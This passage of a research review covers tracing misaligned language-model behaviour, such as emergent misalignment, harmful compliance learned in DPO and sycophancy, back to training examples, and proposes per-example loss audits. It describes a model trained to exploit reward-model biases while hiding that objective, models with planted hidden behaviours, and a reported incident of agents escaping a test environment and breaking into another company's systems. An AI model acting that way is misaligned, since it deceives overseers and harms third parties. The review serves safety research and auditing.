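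Even among gradient methods, plain gradient comparisons and a version with an approximate inverse Hessian produced full rankings with almost no correlation, though one could often be used to predict the other's choices between pairs. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that low rank correlation does not necessarily rule out substituting one method for another. But their predictor fits a separate coefficient for each test example, and this coefficient can be negative. Two methods that rank the documents in exactly opposite orders would therefore get a perfect score. That would be the worst disagreement for an auditor, who needs to know whether a document lowered or raised the loss.

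On the general instruction-tuning dataset, the closest of the five to alignment data, even this lenient test gave only 56% for the inverse-Hessian method and gradients adjusted for Adam. The inverse-Hessian method used a quick approximation instead of EK-FAC, and the study didn't retrain models to check which method was right.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the documents that four of the methods treated as most similar. Word overlap often matched repeated prompt templates. Methods based on gradients, internal states and embeddings sometimes grouped safety refusals with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics were unrelated. If such a method lists knowledge-cutoff answers as the main influences on a refusal, the auditor may have found only a shared way of responding that has little to do with the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

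## Tracing misaligned behaviour to training examples

Emergent misalignment is the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data. Researchers often test attribution on it because they know what the data contains and can retrain the model without parts of it.

### Bad advice with unequal effects

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether all harmful examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment. They used three sets of 5,900 wrong or unsafe answers, about cars, careers and education. In most experiments, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, which had already been through SFT, for one epoch with LoRA. They then asked the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and whether someone can go scuba diving without training. A judge model scored ten answers to each question from 0 to 9, and answers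 scoring below 3 counted as misaligned. The judge considered more than 95% of the answers aligned before this fine-tuning, but about 45% misaligned after fine-tuning on the career advice.

To attribute misalignment in general, the researchers used Quirke and colleagues' software library and calculated a gradient from the judge-scored answers. They weighted each answer by its score minus the average score for that question. For example, if four answers score 8, 8, 1 and 3, the average is 5 and the weights are 3, 3, −4 and −2. The weights add up to zero, so features that all four answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel out, leaving the difference between the aligned and misaligned answers. The researchers then compared this gradient with each training example's gradient, using either EK-FAC or a simpler cosine similarity.

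They then tried different ways of removing a fifth of the career advice and retrained the model 12 times for each, varying the starting values and the data order. WildGuard, in the table, is a classifier that detects harmful prompts and responses.

| Career advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
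| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The least influential examples were also bad advice, yet removing them made the model behave worse. Their milder mistakes may have diluted the effect of the more outrageous answers. One of the most influential answers told a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. Another told someone returning to work to claim to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. In contrast, one of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, which is poor advice but could have come from someone who meant well.

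A judge model rated how wrong and how overconfident each answer was, and these ratings correlated only moderately with influence. Choosing training data by these ratings also changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence did. Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

The scores were informative across the whole ranking. When the researchers trained models on separate tenths of the data, the most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points less. Training repeatedly on just the top 1% (59 examples) produced most of the full dataset's effect. Part of the difference came from how well the models learned the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice in the training domain just under 80% of the time, compared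 with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

The researchers repeated the attribution on ten Qwen and Llama models. All became misaligned, and removing the most influential examples always left a model less misaligned than removing the least influential ones. But the most influential examples differed between models. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. Scores from other models also generally worked less well than OLMo's own for filtering OLMo's data. An auditor therefore can't safely run the attribution on a small model and apply the resulting list to a larger one.

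### Loss as a predictor of influence

Paulo and colleagues also ranked the examples by training loss and by length, then removed increasing shares from the top or bottom of each ranking. On all three datasets, these rankings predicted little or nothing about how misaligned the retrained model would be. This experiment comes close to testing the proposal's fourth premise, that flagged examples predict how a model behaves outside its training data.

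One likely reason is that loss measures how poorly the model predicts an example, not what the model will learn from it. Two pieces of career advice could both have a loss of 2.0, one because it names an obscure certificate and the other because it tells the user to lie. Only the second is likely to make the model more dishonest elsewhere. Consistent with this explanation, cosine similarity worked nearly as well as EK-FAC even though it ignores the size of the gradients and compares only their directions.

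The result is limited evidence against the proposal because all the training data was harmful. Nearly all of it probably opposed the model's earlier alignment training, so the experiment couldn't show whether loss separates examples that conflict with a model's tendencies from those that don't. In an alignment dataset where one refusal in fifty opposes a pretrained disposition, that one might still have an unusually high loss. The ranking also used a single number for each example, so the experiment didn't test learned steps or forgetting events.

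Paulo and colleagues tested whether loss identifies the examples that cause a model to misbehave, whereas the proposal uses high loss to reveal a tendency the model already has. If the loss on a refusal to help with fraud stayed high because the model was inclined to help, it would be a correct warning even if removing that refusal from the data did not change the model's behaviour.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against using loss to decide which harmful examples to delete, but weak evidence against using it to detect a pretrained disposition. Given its results, an auditor still shouldn't assume that an example with an unusual loss had an unusual effect on the model.

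### Tracing a concept instead of a response

Ordinary influence functions start from a particular response, so they may find training examples that share its incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. The groups of training examples that influence functions ranked highest were about legal terms, tax relief and food.

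Their alternative starts from a direction $v$ in the model's hidden states that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil" or sycophantic. If $a(x)$ is the hidden state for a test input $x$, the strength of the trait is $f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the test response's loss with the gradient of this strength. Using the sign convention from the previous section, the influence of training example $z$ is

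$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

A positive value means that giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the trait. For the revenge question, this method found groups of examples about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues show that two cheaper methods are rough approximations of this formula. One, called projection difference, measures

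$$v\cdot\bigl[a(\text{training response})-a(\text{model's own response})\bigr]$$

The other, called vector filter, keeps only the first term, the training response's score. Suppose the training response to one prompt scores 5 for the trait and the model's own response scores 4, while for a second prompt the scores are 3 and −2. Vector filter ranks the first example higher. Projection difference gives 1 and 5, so it ranks the second higher, because training on that example would require a bigger change in the model.

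Projection difference resembles the starting loss in SFT, since both depend on how far a training response is from what the model would have written. The loss rises with any difference, including unfamiliar wording, whereas projection difference measures only the chosen trait. Projection difference could therefore help an auditor distinguish a conflict from an odd style, but the auditor would have to know which trait to look for. Kowal and colleagues didn't test this use.

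The researchers tested the methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. One medical answer suggested that a diabetic skip every third dose of insulin. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the mixtures, ranked the examples, and retrained the models without the highest- or lowest-ranked ones. The table gives the results for the "evil" trait in Qwen and the time to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time to calculate the inverse Hessian.

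| Method | Seconds | Results of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Best on all four datasets |
| Influence function | 1,161 | Worse than Concept Influence on all four |
| Projection difference | 142 | Better than influence functions on opinions and medical advice |
| Vector filter | 57 | Competitive on opinions and medical advice, but poor on mathematics |

The ranking of the methods varied by trait, and projection difference reduced sycophancy most on the opinion and medical datasets. As with the bad career advice, a small share of the data could have a large effect. Training Qwen on all the insecure-code data gave it an "evil" score of about 1%, but Kowal and colleagues report about 10% after training on a subset chosen by influence.

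Vector filter, the method that needs the least compute, also worked on data that nobody had deliberately made harmful. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations of which about 2% to 3% are toxic, raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

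Attribution may be unnecessary, however, when harmful examples are easy to recognise. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model on the rest.

| Method | Share of the harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
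| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Changes in hidden states | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe (a classifier of hidden states) | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.00% |

Filtering the data by attribution with EK-FAC worked only slightly better than removing examples at random, while filtering by a language model that read the data eliminated the misalignment. Paulo and colleagues found that WildGuard was also nearly perfect at spotting bad advice in an even mix of good and bad, although filtering with EK-FAC left slightly less misalignment. Attribution had a clearer advantage when all the examples were bad advice and the task was to find the most harmful ones.

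### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Researchers can test a tracing method by planting harmful examples in the training data and checking whether the method finds them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with an instruction dataset used to fine-tune Llama 2 7B. Only about 6% of the 100 examples that influence functions ranked highest were planted ones, compared with 99.6% for a method based on the model's internal representations. Success on this test may not carry over to ordinary alignment data, where the responsible examples may not differ so clearly from the rest.

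In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied misaligned behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. During its developers' own DPO training, the open model OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused, usually only when the request included a formatting instruction. When asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, the DPO model complied in 95% of 100 samples. Without the word limit, it never complied, and the earlier SFT model refused both versions every time. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

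The researchers traced the behaviour as follows:

1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 for which only the DPO model gave harmful answers, and only with a formatting instruction.
2. They put both models' answers through the SFT model and averaged the hidden states for each answer. Subtracting the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's, then averaging over the 150 requests, gave a direction for the behaviour. They call this direction the probe.
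3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the DPO data, they subtracted the rejected response's average hidden state from the preferred response's.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

As a check, they added the probe direction to the SFT model's hidden states while it was answering. The model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but its compliance with those without one barely changed.

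In the pairs at the top of the ranking, the preferred response complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. One such request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The dataset's developers had collected responses from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. They took the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and chose the rejected one at random from the rest. A refusal doesn't follow instructions about tone or length, so the grading may have favoured compliance when a request included such instructions.

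Goodfire then changed the data, repeated the DPO training and tested the model on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from real conversations.

| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with responses from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

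The success of swapping suggests that many of the labels were wrong. However, swapping slightly lowered the model's score in mathematics, and both swapping and removing pairs made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. When the fewest pairs were removed, a language-model judge and a gradient-based method both reduced harmful responses more than the probe did.

Once the probe existed, ranking the whole dataset took about 12 hours on one H100 processor and cost roughly $30. The gradient-based method took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the judge cost $500. These figures exclude the preparation. To find the 150 requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers from each model to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without formatting instructions. A judge model scored all 3.2 million answers.

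The judge ranked the dataset for $500 by scoring 756,000 responses. Scoring the 3.2 million answers at the same price per response would cost about $2,100, although an auditor would probably need far fewer. The probe and the gradient-based method used the same 150 requests, so preparing them does not reduce the probe's saving over that method. The judge needed no such preparation and could be the cheaper choice for investigating a single behaviour. Retraining the model to confirm the result adds to the cost of every method and was the largest expense in Rosser and Lee's work.

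### Pairs that taught refusal

Goodfire also looked for changes in behaviour without choosing one in advance. The researchers calculated how the DPO model's responses to a random sample of user prompts differed from the SFT model's. They then compared these differences with those between the preferred and rejected responses in a random sample of training pairs, and clustered similar ones.

Two of the clusters contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. In one cluster, the preferred responses in the related training pairs were compliant, which helps explain the change. In the other, the preferred responses were refusals, so the model learned the opposite of what those pairs were meant to teach.

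This resembles what the loss proposal is meant to find. The refusal pairs may have had high losses, but Goodfire didn't report losses for individual pairs. The model could also have fitted these pairs, giving them low losses, and still complied with similar requests from users.

The model already refused the requests in the refusal pairs before DPO began, so those pairs agreed with its tendencies at that point, and the pairs that preferred compliance opposed them. When the researchers removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, harmful compliance fell by 63%. This suggests that the refusal pairs mainly conflicted with other examples in the same dataset. If the loss record had flagged the refusal pairs, an auditor following the proposal might instead conclude that they had failed to overcome a strong pretrained tendency to comply.

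This would be a case of the competition between examples described earlier. Suppose 300 pairs push a model towards complying with a certain kind of request and 200 push it towards refusing, each pair with equal strength. The net effect is that of 100 compliance pairs, so the loss on the refusal pairs rises. An auditor who looked only at those 200 losses could mistake the rise for resistance from a pretrained disposition.

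Pretraining may still have contributed. Base models don't usually refuse requests, and the compliance pairs may have been easy to learn because they revived a tendency that SFT had only suppressed. The 37% of harmful behaviour that remained after filtering could come partly from that tendency, from compliance pairs that the probe missed, or from general training to follow instructions. Repeating DPO with the refusal pairs but none of the compliance pairs would help separate these causes. If the model still moved towards compliance, the case for an older tendency would be stronger.

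Some of the refusal pairs may not represent what developers want, either. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs in the probe's list, the preferred response refused to write a sarcastic critique of inconsistencies in a children's television show. A model would arguably be better if it did not learn this refusal.

### Behaviours with earlier origins

Researchers at Goodfire later found a similar problem in Dolci, a newer set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for OLMo 3. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) reports that DPO made several models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one training pair in which the user invents a world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. The preferred response plays along and the rejected one refuses.

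Bhalla and colleagues predicted such changes before running DPO. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They expected DPO to strengthen the features that were more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed for patterns across the whole dataset, and 58% for patterns tied to particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

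One such pattern involved fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred responses contained the story, and the rejected ones were refusals. Ai2 (2026), the developer of OLMo, points out that few researchers would think to test for this behaviour.

Finding the examples didn't always let Bhalla and colleagues prevent the behaviour. When they filtered out the questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, so the model had probably learned some of this behaviour before DPO. They also tried to reduce four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, but the only statistically significant reduction was in how often the model invented links to resources on sensitive topics.

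Rosser and Lee had similar trouble with ordinary SFT data. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, politically liberal answers and refusal. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples using several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. Except for refusal, this rarely worked better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid.

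Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same behaviours, but it didn't increase refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect the model had already learned an assistant persona before SFT, and almost any assistant-like data could bring it out. Their shortened training only weakly imitated the real process, producing usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official model.

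The alignment data may often not contain the source of a behaviour, but an attribution method will still rank some alignment example first. To find out whether the highest-ranked examples matter, an auditor can retrain the model without them and compare the result with that of removing random examples instead. If the two results are about the same, the behaviour may come from earlier training, or its causes may be spread too widely through the alignment data for filtering to remove.

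## How the signals would work as a safety audit

No developer or auditor appears to have published an audit based on the losses of individual alignment examples. The procedure described here is a proposal based on the evidence in earlier sections. It assumes that the auditor has the starting model, all the alignment data and enough compute to repeat the training.

### A possible procedure

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 100,000 alignment examples, some of which teach candid feedback instead of flattery. The auditor could proceed as follows:

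1. Score every example on the starting model. For a demonstration, record the loss on each target token, then write an opposite response of similar length and style and record its loss too. For a preference pair, store both responses' log-probabilities. For a reinforcement-learning prompt, sample enough answers to estimate a success rate.
2. Train the model with several random seeds, since a single run's ranking is partly noise, and repeat the measurements at fixed checkpoints.
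3. List the examples that are slow, forgotten or never fitted in most of the runs, using criteria chosen in advance.
4. Look for the known rival causes by rechecking labels, rewriting odd wording, testing for missing skills and collecting more votes on contested examples. Remove the examples that these explain.
5. Group the examples by topic and find the topics where an unusually large share remains on the list.
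6. Write new prompts on those topics and on some randomly chosen ones, and compare how often the trained model misbehaves.

Many of the checkpoints should come early. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models' positions on topics such as immigration changed during fine-tuning. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. An auditor with ten evenly spaced checkpoints would have seen the model only before and after most of that change.

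Scoring examples at each checkpoint also takes compute. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring it, so scoring all 100,000 examples at 20 checkpoints would take almost seven times as much as a one-epoch training run. Scoring them at five checkpoints would take about 1.7 times as much as the training run.

A single loss threshold is a poor way to decide which preference pairs were never fitted. The auditor can instead use the theorem from Chen, Malladi and colleagues to set a separate threshold for each pair, which is lower the more strongly the reference model favoured the rejected response.

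The auditor should form the topics without looking at the losses, because a group chosen for its high losses will have a high average whatever the cause. Bhalla and colleagues took a similar precaution with preference data. They grouped pairs of responses by topic, ignoring which response people preferred, and then checked how the preferred responses differed from the rejected ones. They also compared each group with the rest of the dataset and kept only differences that had the same direction in both halves of the data. An auditor could apply both checks to the share of flagged examples in each topic.

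### How many flags would be real

Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 examples are true conflicts. Suppose also that the audit has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 800 of them, and a false alarm rate of 10%, so it also flags 9,900 of the other 99,000. The share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{800}{800+9{,}900}=\frac{800}{10{,}700}\approx7.5\%$$

An auditor would have to read about 13 flagged examples to find one conflict, and would still miss 200 conflicts. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of flags that are real conflicts to only 9.2%, while reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to 45%. Better checks for other causes of a flag would therefore help much more than a more sensitive signal.

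These rates are assumptions, since no study has measured either for conflicts with pretrained dispositions. The true sensitivity could be much lower than 80%, especially in DPO, where the loss can fall on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. More seeds would reduce only the false alarms caused by noise.

Grouping by topic helps if the conflicts are concentrated in a few topics. Suppose the dataset has 200 topics with 500 examples each, and five of them contain 200 conflicts each. A topic without conflicts would have about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of 6.7 if the false alarms were independent. Each of the five would have about 190 flags, 160 from the conflicts and 30 from its other examples. A threshold of 80 flags would pick out all five topics and almost no others.

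If the same 1,000 conflicts were spread evenly, each topic would have five conflicts and about 53 or 54 flags. The auditor could not tell that count from the 50 flags expected by chance.

False alarms may also be concentrated in certain topics. Ten topics made up of hard mathematics or contested refusals could each have 190 flags without containing any conflicts, even if the overall false alarm rate were still 10%. The auditor would then find 15 suspicious topics, five of them with real conflicts. Fifteen topics are still far easier to review than 10,700 examples, and the new prompts in the last step should help separate the real conflicts from the false alarms.

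Once the auditor has a list of topics, it may be simpler to test the model on all of them than to use the loss record to choose among them. Two hundred prompts on each of 200 topics, with ten answers per prompt, would produce 400,000 answers, far fewer than the 3.2 million that Goodfire's researchers sampled to investigate a single behaviour in OLMo 2. The loss record would therefore be most useful for finding problems too narrow for a broad test to cover, such as flattery that appears only when a user shares a business plan. But narrow topics contain fewer examples, which makes their flag counts noisier. With 100 examples per topic and a 10% false alarm rate, about one topic in eight would have 14 or more flags by chance.

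### Signals available before training

An auditor can compute the reference model's length-adjusted log-ratio in favour of the rejected response by scoring each preference pair once, which takes much less compute than tracking each example's loss during training. For demonstrations, the auditor can compare the target response with an opposite one. The log-ratio directly measures the model's preference between two responses, so it reflects a disposition more closely than learning speed does, but it does not predict whether training will change that preference.

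Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues studied a different early signal in their work on emergent misalignment. They tested whether a model's hidden states before harmful fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer harmfully afterwards. For two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters each, they recorded the hidden states for each test question without its answer. They measured how strongly these states pointed along 150 random directions and used a regression on those measurements to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much of the variation in these scores the regression explained for questions not used to fit it. The ranges cover two ways of summarising the hidden states.

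| Fine-tuning data and test questions | Pretrained model's hidden states | Instruction-tuned model's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, 1,414 general questions | 41–44% | 39–44% |
| Risky financial advice, 320 harmfulness questions | 46–48% | 49–52% |
| Insecure code, 320 harmfulness questions | 27–32% | 22–38% |

On the general questions, the typical error fell from about 26.5 points when guessing the average score to about 20. The pretrained model's answers were less informative. Their harmlessness scores correlated with those of the fine-tuned models at about 0.3 on average, which corresponds to roughly 9% of the variation. However, base models follow instructions badly, so those scores may be a poor measure of the pretrained model's tendencies.

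This method can't fully replace a training run because, although the hidden states come from before fine-tuning, fitting the regression requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues don't report whether a regression fitted to one run would work for another. They also predicted answers to test questions, not the losses of training examples, and used only Qwen models and LoRA for this part of the study. Part of the result could reflect subject matter, since hidden states represent what a question is about and harmful fine-tuning may affect some subjects more than others.

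*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) predicted failures mainly by having language models read the training data. Its benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy and deception. The task is to forecast whether fine-tuning will significantly increase how often a model picks misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. One language model inspects a dataset, and another rates how consistently the dataset pushes towards each failure. A regression then combines the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how common the failure usually is and how often the target model already shows it.

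On unseen datasets and five models stronger than those used to fit the regression, the system had an AUC of 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. Frontier models asked directly for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The target model's initial failure rate alone scored 0.410. Within a single kind of failure, the models that got worse tended to have started with slightly lower failure rates. Chen, Lee and colleagues attribute this mostly to their scoring, which subtracts the starting rate and so gives models with higher starting rates a smaller gain. They rule out a lack of room for the rate to rise, because starting rates were only about 3%.

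The score of 0.410 is weak evidence against measuring dispositions before alignment training, because Chen, Lee and colleagues were trying to predict which failures fine-tuning would make worse. An auditor of alignment data wants to know which existing tendencies the training will fail to remove. A model that flatters users in half its answers both before and after training would show no increase, but it has the kind of tendency the auditor is looking for.

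The system was less clearly useful for individual examples. It helped a classifier find sycophancy and poor coding help that had been inserted into a mixed dataset. Models fine-tuned on ordinary conversations filtered with the system also did better on the multiple-choice questions than models fine-tuned on unfiltered ones. But in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misbehaviour rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without, and the error bars overlapped.

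A third approach simulates the effect of a dataset without training on it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's hidden states over the training examples and added the average to its hidden states while it answered test questions. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. For data that subtly encouraged a preference for pandas, the method predicted that the rate of that preference would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and fine-tuning raised it to 30.0%. For data that encouraged a preference for New York City, the method predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4% after fine-tuning.

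The method also depends on how strongly the average is added. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, but an auditor couldn't tell which strength was best before knowing the outcome. The researchers tested whole datasets and left identifying individual examples to future work.

### What access to training data adds

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues tested how much access to training data helps auditors. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward models used to score its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then tried to discover the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several succeeded but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed.

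The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the unsuccessful team could only query the model, while a successful one also had its weights. The game also provides little evidence about loss records. The model had learned the hidden objective from its training data, so an auditor could learn about it by reading examples that the model may have fitted well.

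Even accurate evidence may not help an auditor who can't separate it from noise. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator different tools for finding hidden behaviours in 56 specially trained models. With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. A tool that generated varied openings for the model to continue raised this to 58.0%. With summaries of 50 suspicious conversations, the rate was 30.9%, slightly lower than with ordinary chat access. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could find relevant evidence without improving the result, because the investigator underused them, couldn't tell signal from noise or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A list of flags in which 92.5% are false alarms would make these problems worse.

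Few people outside a developer could carry out the audit. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the model's owner as the typical holder of training data and checkpoints. A company that uses someone else's model usually has only its own logs and settings, and a regulator called in after an incident typically starts with the model's inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls outside access to training data and source code "currently highly limited" and says third-party access depends on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities typically get days rather than weeks, which would leave little time for retraining.

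A recent investigation at OpenAI illustrates the limits. After the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers conducted the only external inquiry, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the inquiry covered seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

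Goyal and colleagues also found that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access to a model by using more queries or computing power. In their experiments, queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating unfairness, but less for detecting manipulated answers. None of their three tasks involved training records, and more queries to a finished model can't recover the order in which it learned its examples.

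In July 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed that third parties routinely assess whole training runs. These assessments could cover intermediate checkpoints, SFT datasets, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to carry them out, and they could include an audit of per-example loss. Until outsiders have this access, they can try the audit on open models such as OLMo, whose alignment data is public.

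### A test of the proposal itself

No published study appears to have compared the loss trajectories of individual alignment examples with independently measured pretrained dispositions. In the closest experiment, Bruijns and colleagues gave small models different pretraining and found that the models had similar average losses during fine-tuning but differed in rule-breaking on new prompts. They did not compare losses on individual examples.

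A quick first check could use the released training data from AuditBench. Some of its models learned each hidden behaviour from 3,000 demonstrations mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The same Claude model wrote the assistant's replies in both sets, which should limit differences in style. Researchers could reduce the demonstrations to 1% of the mixture, repeat the fine-tuning and see whether the demonstrations had unusually high losses. However, the starting model had already been through alignment training, so a high loss might reflect a conflict with that training instead of with pretraining.

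A proper test would need models with deliberately different pretraining. The four models from Tice and colleagues are a good starting point, but they differ only in what they learned about AI systems' behaviour, and one model may learn everything more slowly than another. A better design would give two models opposite dispositions on two topics. Model P's pretraining documents would show AI systems that flatter users but admit their mistakes, while model Q's would show systems that give users candid feedback but hide their mistakes. Both models would then train on the same examples, which teach candour and admitting mistakes.

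Suppose the average learned steps were as follows:

| Model | Examples teaching candour | Examples teaching admission of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| P | 300 (conflict) | 260 |
| Q | 220 | 280 (conflict) |

The model with the conflict is 80 steps slower on candour and 20 steps slower on admitting mistakes. Averaging the two differences gives an estimated delay of 50 steps from conflict:

$$\frac{(300-220)+(280-260)}{2}=50$$

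This calculation cancels out any difference in difficulty between the topics and the general difference in speed between the models, which here is 30 steps.

The two sets of pretraining documents should describe flattery and candour equally often, in the same order, and differ only in which the AI chooses. Otherwise one model might learn the examples faster because it represents the distinction more clearly, as Im and Li's aligned models apparently did. Order matters because of what Bruijns and colleagues also found when they taught small models to refuse one of two string-copying tasks. Early in fine-tuning, models that had practised both tasks equally throughout pretraining often refused the wrong task too, but models that had mostly practised one task first rarely did. The researchers should therefore measure how far apart each model's hidden states for the two behaviours are before alignment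 training begins.

Researchers would also need to measure the dispositions without using the training losses. One method comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who asked 550 questions on 11 topics at each checkpoint, sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. Its classifications agreed with the researchers' own judgments in 92% of a sample of 100. For the proposed test, a judge could instead classify answers to new prompts as candid or flattering.

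The test should begin with SFT, since every DPO pair starts with the same loss. A later DPO stage would need pairs whose responses clearly differ in candour. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in standard preference datasets often express almost the same values, and that training on them barely changed the positions a model had adopted during SFT. The loss on such a pair would be weak evidence for or against a conflict over values.

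The researchers could measure the audit's sensitivity and false alarm rate by planting 1,000 conflicting examples among 100,000, along with known numbers of wrong labels, rare cases and oddly worded responses. The people analysing the losses shouldn't know which kind each example is. A second run should contain many more conflicting examples, because the charter experiment suggests that a model may learn a consistent set of examples quickly even when they oppose an earlier disposition.

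After training, the researchers would test both models on new prompts. They would then compare how well the full loss trajectories, the losses before training and the starting model's behaviour had each predicted the models' failures. If the trajectories predicted no better than the other two, an auditor would have little reason to record them. The pretraining documents should also include a disposition that no alignment example opposes, such as favouring a successor that shares the AI's own values, so the researchers can see whether it survives training.
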